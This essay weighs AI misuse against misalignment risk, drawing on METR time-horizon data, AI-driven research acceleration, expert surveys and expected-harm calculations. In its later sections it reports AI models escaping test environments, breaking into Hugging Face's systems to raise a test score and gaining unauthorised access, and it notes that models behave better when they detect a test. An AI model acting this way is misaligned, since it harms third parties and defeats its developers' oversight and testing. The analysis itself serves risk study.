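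In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the number of months until the horizon reaches *H* hours is

3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(*H* / 27).

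A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours. Reaching it would take 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months, so it would happen in early September 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings and would happen in about October 2028.

These dates depend on the measurements being roughly right. The rise from one hour to 27 took 20 months, or 4.2 months per doubling. That is slower than METR's estimate, although the change of tasks makes the start and end points hard to compare. METR also has to estimate how long some tasks take humans, because few or no people completed them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too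 long or too short.

| Assumption | Doublings to a 167-hour horizon | Months from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| 27 hours now, doubling every 4.2 months | 2.6 | 11 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer, doubling every 3.6 months | 1.4 | 5 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter, doubling every 3.6 months | 3.8 | 14 |

Even a large error in estimating the horizon changes the projected date by only a few months, because the horizon grows exponentially. A change in the growth rate would matter much more, and the trend may not last.

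Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This finding makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it casts little doubt on the recent doublings, because the best models had already passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025.

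Single results deserve more caution than the trend. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called this guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to the original guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

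### Why a month-long horizon would not be superintelligence

A model with a month-long horizon would resemble a skilled but unreliable contractor. If a project had ten month-long stages and the model had a 50% chance of completing each one, it would finish the whole project about once in 1,000 attempts, assuming nobody corrected its mistakes. The horizon is also measured against skilled people rather than the best, and the length of a task is a poor guide to how much insight it needs. Very few of the programmers who could do a month of routine work could prove a famous conjecture, however long they had.

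In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude (as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). These results make it very hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. In some parts of mathematics, AI may already meet the standard that a superintelligence would, by definition, meet in nearly all intellectual work.

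Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, however, because a computer can check a proof. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best when a program can tell good results from bad ones. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. People had also chosen the problems in advance and stated them precisely. A researcher has to decide which question is worth months of work, and may not find out for years whether the choice was right.

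METR's latest tests included some open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised that models struggled with these tasks.

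Results from ordinary work are lower still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. At OpenAI, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They were good at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

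In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such company data with extrapolations from METR's. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. One extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes. Some real tasks may be impossible as described, which would explain part of the gap. If a tenth were impossible, a model would have to complete eight ninths of the others to reach 80%. That would lower the measured horizon, but probably not by a factor of 33.

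Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a system could be bad at most office work but very good at improving AI.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to accelerate AI research, and the evidence on this conflicts. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), the loss is

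*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity (*e*<sup>*L*</sup>, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Based on the usual relationship between computing power and loss, one would have expected the decline to slow.

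AI doing research is one possible cause of the faster fall in loss. Another, proposed by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly as that backlog runs out, whereas self-improvement should keep it falling fast or make it fall faster. The data cover only about nine months since the change, all from one company, which is too little to decide between the two explanations.

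Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Two such indexes do not show the sudden change seen in the loss. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that predicts text much better might therefore gain less from reasoning at length.

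The strongest evidence that AI is accelerating AI research comes from Anthropic's internal data. METR examined the data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

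In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated parts of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

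Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely for the partial automation that the October report describes, or the situation may have changed in the weeks between. Anthropic may also be ahead of Google in using AI for research. The report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it gives reasons for its assessment.

OpenAI is somewhere between them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, decisions that METR's tests suggest AI handles badly.

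Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, an explosion does not necessarily follow. If the speed stayed doubled, three years of progress would take 18 months, but research would not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says continued acceleration would require a feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, that labour produces more useful research, and the research produces better models. A constraint at any step could stop the acceleration. The most likely constraint is computing power, because extra researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson considers the doubling strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence for an explosion, since a shortage of chips could still slow progress later.

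### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

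This was a real cyberattack without a malicious user. The models attacked a company to get a better score on a test, and nobody had asked them to attack it, so the case counts as misalignment rather than misuse. It also didn't require a superintelligence, only models that were good at hacking, a badly chosen way of pursuing a goal and a faulty barrier. The case is evidence against the view that misalignment is purely speculative.

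The attack was a loss of control only in a limited sense. The agents worked over a weekend apparently because nobody at OpenAI noticed in time, not because the company was unable to stop them. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default, although it carefully monitored agents doing ordinary internal work. Better monitoring could have shortened the attack, but it would do much less against a system able to hide from its monitors or run where its developer could not reach it.

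Experts drew different lessons from the attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain current ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, replied in effect that OpenAI had not really tried to contain its models. Nuclear operators often cut such systems off from the internet, which OpenAI had not done. Her criticism explains why the attack was possible and suggests that the next one is preventable. Hobbhahn's worry remains, because a developer that made this mistake with a limited model could make another when its models are dangerous.

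The public still does not know how long the agents ran, whether they worked together or what instructions they had. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack. Laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Most known cases are therefore ones that companies chose to reveal or victims discovered, and nobody can calculate how often such failures happen.

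### Control inside the AI companies

The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face incident, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its restricted environment. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an internal version of Claude Mythos had gained unauthorised access. The company realised this after a researcher received an email from the model. OpenAI's employee told Booth that the company always tries to fix such gaps but cannot anticipate everything "a creative AI can do".

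On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains these models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

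The pauses show that OpenAI could still stop its models and was willing to accept some delay. They also show that the problem came back within two months of the Hugging Face attack, despite the attention it had received. The 35-second limit starts when someone gives the order, so it would have helped little over the July weekend unless somebody had been watching.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training. These accounts are second-hand and give no failure rate, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. But the employees have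 seen systems that outsiders have not, and their worry is more specific than a general fear of superintelligence.

Keeping a model inside the company is not a complete answer, as Anthropic told Axios. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and a company that uses a model for its own research gives it access to valuable systems whether or not customers can use the model.

Developers could control a model better if they could check its aims directly, which interpretability researchers try to do by working out what happens inside it. On 3 December Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating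 internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

If METR's trend continued for eighteen months, the time horizon would double five times to about 860 hours, or five months of human work. The tools would then have to become reliable on models far more capable than those the team can study today.

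Behavioural tests have a different weakness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere than bad behaviour is, since a model that detects a test has less reason to misbehave. METR is considering more realistic simulations but does not know whether they will work.

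The companies acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to capability and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a flawed basis for such limits. But Kaplan agrees with the aim and argues that uncertainty about alignment makes it essential to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

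### Lasting aims and the power to pursue them

A takeover would require more than poor containment. The theoretical argument for a takeover concerns a system that keeps pursuing an unintended goal and can defeat people who try to stop it. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of either trait.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules, in effect, to get a better test score. No public evidence suggests that they were hostile to people or would have pursued the same goal in their next task. Evidence of a lasting aim might be, for example, a model that worked towards the same unauthorised result in many unrelated tasks, even when this lowered its reward or when it believed nobody was watching. Researchers could miss such behaviour with today's tools, so its absence from the public record is only mildly reassuring.

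Seizing power would also take far more than breaking into a company. A system would need to keep itself running on computers that its developer could not switch off, obtain money and hardware, and survive a response from governments once people noticed. The latest models have succeeded against a simulated company network with no security team defending it, but that is only a small part of what would be needed. No AI system is known to have kept operating despite a determined attempt to shut it down.

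AI systems can cause harm without having a lasting aim or seeking power, though. The botnet Amodei fears could come from many agents doing ordinary tasks badly, and the Hugging Face attack would have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. People who consider misuse the more pressing risk can still reasonably call an AI takeover speculative, but it is no longer speculative that AI systems can cause damage nobody asked for.

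## Weighing likelihood against severity

A danger can deserve attention because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Risk analysts combine the two by calculating expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. By that measure, extinction outweighs most forms of misuse even if it is very unlikely. But the ranking can change depending on how far people trust tiny probabilities, whether they count future people, how far effort can reduce each risk, and how soon each could occur. In a survey, 272 experts put misuse slightly ahead of misalignment over five years, but the survey's definition of catastrophe doesn't distinguish a million deaths from human extinction.

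### Expected harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills one million people within five years. The expected harm is

0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 deaths.

The attack would kill either a million people or nobody, so 100,000 is an average over the possible outcomes, not a prediction. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. It has the same expected harm at the probability *p* for which

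*p* × 8,000,000,000 = 100,000.

This gives *p* = 0.0000125, or one chance in 80,000. If expected deaths are all that matters, anyone who thinks a superintelligence is more likely than that to kill everyone in the same five years should rank it above the attack.

The break-even point depends on how many people the attack would kill:

| Deaths in an attack with a 10% chance | Expected deaths | Probability at which extinction matches it |
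|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0000125% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.00125% |
| 100 million | 10 million | 0.125% |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 1.25% |

Only a pandemic could plausibly reach the last two rows. A 10% chance of a pandemic that killed a billion people would mean more expected deaths than a 1% chance of extinction, but no realistic cyberattack or stolen election would come close. If expected deaths determine which risk comes first, the case for misuse depends almost entirely on bioterrorism.

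Using a single death toll for each danger also leaves out the range of possible outcomes. Suppose the 10% chance of an attack consists of a 9.9% chance of a million deaths and a 0.1% chance of a billion. The expected toll is then 1,099,000 deaths, and more than 90% of it comes from the less likely outcome. Concern about misuse, like concern about superintelligence, may therefore be mostly about unlikely, extreme outcomes.

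### What can change the ranking

People are bad at judging very small probabilities. Nobody can tell from experience whether an unprecedented event has one chance in 80,000 or one in 8 million, though the difference changes the expected harm a hundredfold. Some people therefore ignore probabilities below a certain level. This avoids the reasoning that Richards and colleagues liken to Pascal's wager, but it applies only if the probability is below that level. Suppose someone thinks the argument that superintelligence threatens extinction would imply a 5% risk if it were sound, gives it one chance in 100 of being sound, and sees no risk otherwise. Their overall probability of extinction is 0.05%, which is 40 times the break-even point for an attack that kills a million people.

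The calculation so far counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If there would otherwise have been 100 billion of them, and each counted as much as someone alive now, the loss would be 108 billion lives and the break-even point would fall to about 0.00009%, just under one in a million. Philosophers disagree about whether to count these lives. Some argue that never being born harms nobody, since there is no one to miss out. Others reply that a future full of good lives is better than an empty one, even if nobody would be there to regret the loss. An intermediate view might count each future life at 1% of a present one, which would add only 1 billion to the 8 billion and barely change the result.

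The value of future people matters most when the comparison is close. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can rank it above a 10% chance of a million deaths without counting future people, but would have to give them some weight to rank it above a 10% chance of a billion deaths.

Money should also go where it reduces harm the most, which may not be where the expected harm is greatest. Suppose $100 million spent on defences would halve the risk of the million-death attack, from 10% to 5%. That would save 50,000 expected lives. The same money spent on alignment research would save as many if it cut the probability of extinction by 0.000625 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.999375%. No experiment could detect a change that small. Work on misuse has a real advantage here, because its supporters can at least measure how many dangerous orders a screening system stops. But the required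 reduction is so small that alignment research might easily exceed it without anyone knowing.

People can often leave a later danger until they know more about it, which favours working on the earlier one first. But a danger due in eight years that needs ten years of research is more urgent than one due in two years that needs six months of repairs. The length of a forecast also affects how the risks compare. A steady risk of 2% a year adds up to about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty, while a danger that starts in the sixth year does not appear in a five-year forecast.

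### The survey of 272 experts

The most detailed comparison of AI risks is the survey that Axios cited alongside the fears of company leaders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them change their minds without deferring to the most famous among them.

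The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. For each risk in their own fields, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns.

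| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new mitigation (95% interval) | With mitigation | Experts choosing it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | – |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | – |
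| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | – |
| Disinformation and influence | – | 5–10% | 22.1% |

The 17% figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9% reported with mitigation and the reported 8-point reduction from mitigation. The ranges in the last two rows are inferred from the finding that, with mitigation, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five stayed above 10%. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

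The estimate for deliberate misuse is four points higher than the one for misalignment, but that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Different people also produced the two estimates. In the survey, 84 experts declared expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 125 in misalignment, and people may choose a field because they already think it dangerous. The survey is therefore weak evidence that misuse is the more likely source of catastrophe, but fairly good evidence that people who study these risks take both seriously.

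The votes on top concerns avoid part of this problem because everyone could choose from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks, grouped as one option, came first, but only about a quarter of the experts chose it. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received up to 12.5% of the votes, about half the leading risk's share. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 18% chose misalignment, but it misidentifies the leading concern, so this figure may also be wrong.

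Election manipulation falls under disinformation and influence, a category that also includes mass surveillance and censorship. Falsehoods that AI systems spread by accident belong to a separate category, false information. Disinformation came third in the votes but was not among the five most severe risks. The experts seem to have considered it common and corrosive, but less likely than weapons to cause a catastrophe.

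With mitigation, the estimate falls by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and by about 47% for misalignment, so the panel apparently expected ordinary precautions to help about equally with both. This is evidence against the view that only misuse has known remedies. However, Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions or ask about their cost. Each expert may therefore have imagined a different set, and the results cannot show where an extra dollar would do the most good.

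### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

In its survey, MIT FutureTech classed a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, and outcomes such as the worldwide collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state as catastrophic. It told experts to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm, so financial losses alone were enough for a catastrophic rating. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* summarises the result as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, which overlooks the purely financial harm that could also count towards that figure.

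Some experts apparently counted the total damage from many separate crimes rather than from a single disaster. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceeded the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", and a comment about financial scams used the same figure. The threshold was $100 billion, so these experts had evidently spread it over five years. If many others did the same, part of the 21% is a forecast that ordinary cybercrime will continue. That forecast may be right, but people don't usually call ordinary cybercrime a catastrophe.

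The categories are also too broad to settle which danger should come first. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines bioterrorism with malware and autonomous weapons, so it includes military as well as terrorist uses. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse or misalignment, and an AI system that helped to make a bioweapon could belong in both categories. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against adding the probabilities together. Competition overlaps with the other risks too. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, calls it a risk "that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

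The 17% for misalignment is not an estimate of takeover by a superintelligence either. One expert expected many narrow AI agents, each doing limited damage, in the next five years and thought a single superintelligence was less likely. The botnet that Amodei fears would count as a catastrophe if it cost $100 billion, even though people could recover from it.

The most serious limitation for this comparison is that the top level of harm starts at a million deaths and has no upper limit. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people, yet it falls into the same category. Suppose every catastrophe in the survey killed exactly a million people, except that a fraction *q* of the misalignment catastrophes caused extinction. Misalignment would have the higher expected death toll if

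0.17 × [(1 − *q*) × 1 million + *q* × 8 billion] > 0.21 × 1 million.

This is true whenever *q* is above about 0.003%, or one in 34,000. The four-point gap between the two risks is therefore almost irrelevant to expected deaths. Expected deaths depend mainly on how often each kind of catastrophe would kill everyone, which the survey did not cover. The worst cases matter for weapons too, since a few engineered pandemics that each killed far more than a million people could put misuse ahead again.

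The answers also predate the events of 2026. One expert predicted that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer about 40 to 80 hours, and called this a conservative estimate. In November 2026 METR put the longest time horizon at 27 hours. At METR's doubling rate, the horizon would pass 40 hours in about January 2027, although METR's measure requires success only half the time. The experts also answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A new survey might well give higher figures for both misalignment and cyberattacks, but it is hard to guess which would rise more.

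Saeri and colleagues point out that many safety regulators would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Dam regulators, for example, would require the owner to reduce such a risk. This standard supports action against both dangers but does not rank them.

### Forecasts of extinction

Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows a tenfold difference. They also report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. These probabilities are much lower than 21%, but they apply to a far greater harm. A 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 2.8 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 80,000. A 21% chance of one million deaths amounts to 210,000.

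The best-known of these exercises is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About 170 people took part, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally debated them in mixed groups before submitting new ones. The organisers hoped that having to persuade one another would lead participants to share good arguments and perhaps narrow their disagreements.

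The specialists and superforecasters remained far apart. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, reported that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from an engineered pathogen, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. Both groups thought AI was more likely than an engineered pathogen to end humanity, about 3 times more likely by the specialists' estimates and 38 times by the superforecasters'.

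The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 300 times the break-even point of 0.00125%. That forecast covers the rest of the century, but if the risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.024% in any five years, still almost 20 times the break-even point. Someone can therefore accept the more sceptical forecast and still conclude that extinction from AI has a higher expected death toll than a 10% chance of an attack that kills a million people.

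Neither group is obviously right. Specialists know more about the technology but may have entered the field because it worried them. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions answered within months or a few years, usually with similar past events to learn from. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes but accepts that the forecasts may be wrong. The tournament's AI forecasts have an extra weakness because they were made before ChatGPT appeared. Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress since then, as they did with the virology test, and people who expected slower progress would probably have expected less danger this century.

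In a later study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues tried harder to find the source of the disagreement by bringing together 22 people with opposing views. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Long discussion did not bring the groups much closer. If the catastrophe meant extinction, even the sceptics' figure would imply 9.6 million expected deaths. Sceptics who still put misuse first need a reason other than the low probability, such as distrust of estimates this small or doubt that anyone can reduce the risk today.

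Surveys of AI researchers add more opinions but no track record. In the larger survey that Smith cites, by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers also judged which AI scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. The most common choice was the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, at 86%, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%, and 73% chose dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. All three involve misuse, although the median researcher surveyed gave extinction or something similarly bad a 5% chance. People seem to worry most about what they can easily picture, regardless of the expected harm implied by their own estimates. They may also reasonably care about harms other than deaths.

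### The International AI Safety Report

Governments wanting a neutral summary of the evidence are likely to turn to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Governments nominated many of its advisers, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content, so it is not a statement of government policy. It also makes no specific policy recommendations.

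According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the report classes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, in the same category as unreliable answers. These categories reflect how harm arises and give little idea of how severe it is, since a chatbot's invented medical advice and an AI system that nobody can stop are both malfunctions.

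The evidence is incomplete for both malicious use and loss of control. Computer Weekly reports that malicious use "remains difficult to assess" because nobody collects systematic data on how common or severe it is. Experts still disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

Better incident reporting could supply much of the missing data on fraud and cyberattacks within a few years, because these happen often enough to count. It would help little with bioterrorism, where a record without a disaster might only mean that a rare event has not happened yet. No useful record could exist for a permanent loss of control over AI, because it could happen only once. Estimates of that risk will have to rest on the premises that researchers can test.

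## Whether work on one risk helps or hinders work on the other

Warnings about superintelligence do not seem to make the public care less about the harm AI already does. Nobody has measured whether these warnings take up legislators' time or research money that would otherwise go to preventing misuse. Some measures, such as stopping thieves from stealing a model, reduce the risk of both misuse and loss of control, while others reduce only one. A few reduce one risk but increase the other, and the hardest of these to decide on is whether to restrict open-weight models.

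### The distraction argument

Critics have called fears of superintelligence a distraction since at least 2016. Their argument needs three premises:

- Warnings of extinction attract attention and money.
- Attention and money are limited, so present harms get less of both.
- Present harms deserve them more.

Researchers who study bias and inequality in AI complain that people worried about extinction have recruited students, placed allies in influential jobs and steered governments towards their own concerns, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Those worried about extinction dispute that they have more resources than these researchers. The paper also finds that the two groups support many of the same policies.

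The present harms cited in this argument are usually biased algorithms, misinformation and job losses, so even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to put bioterrorism ahead of superintelligence.

There is some evidence against the first premise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings about extinction may therefore be a poor way to hold the public's attention, though they could still appeal to officials and wealthy donors.

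### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second premise in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

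Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

| Rating | Effect of extinction headlines, first test | Effect in June 2024 |
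|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested (adjusted *P* = 0.051), and it did not reappear in a larger, final experiment about three weeks later. Participants in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

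This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, since participants gave their ratings soon after reading. Ratings are also an imperfect test of whether the risks compete for limited attention, because a participant can give every harm the highest rating, while a legislator has to divide limited time among bills.

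### The premises one by one

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from newspapers and blogs. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects, which together draw attention away from present harms:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
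- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws about AI systems that do not exist yet.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, as they are in debates about many other industries. Tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play down the dangers of their products, so executives can evidently influence these debates without talking about extinction.

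Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer discussion away from present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and withdrew the feature. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

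The last example is out of date, because lawmakers now do legislate for more dangerous systems. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk. It covers both AI that helps people make weapons and AI that evades its developer's control, so legislators did not have to choose between addressing misuse and addressing loss of control.

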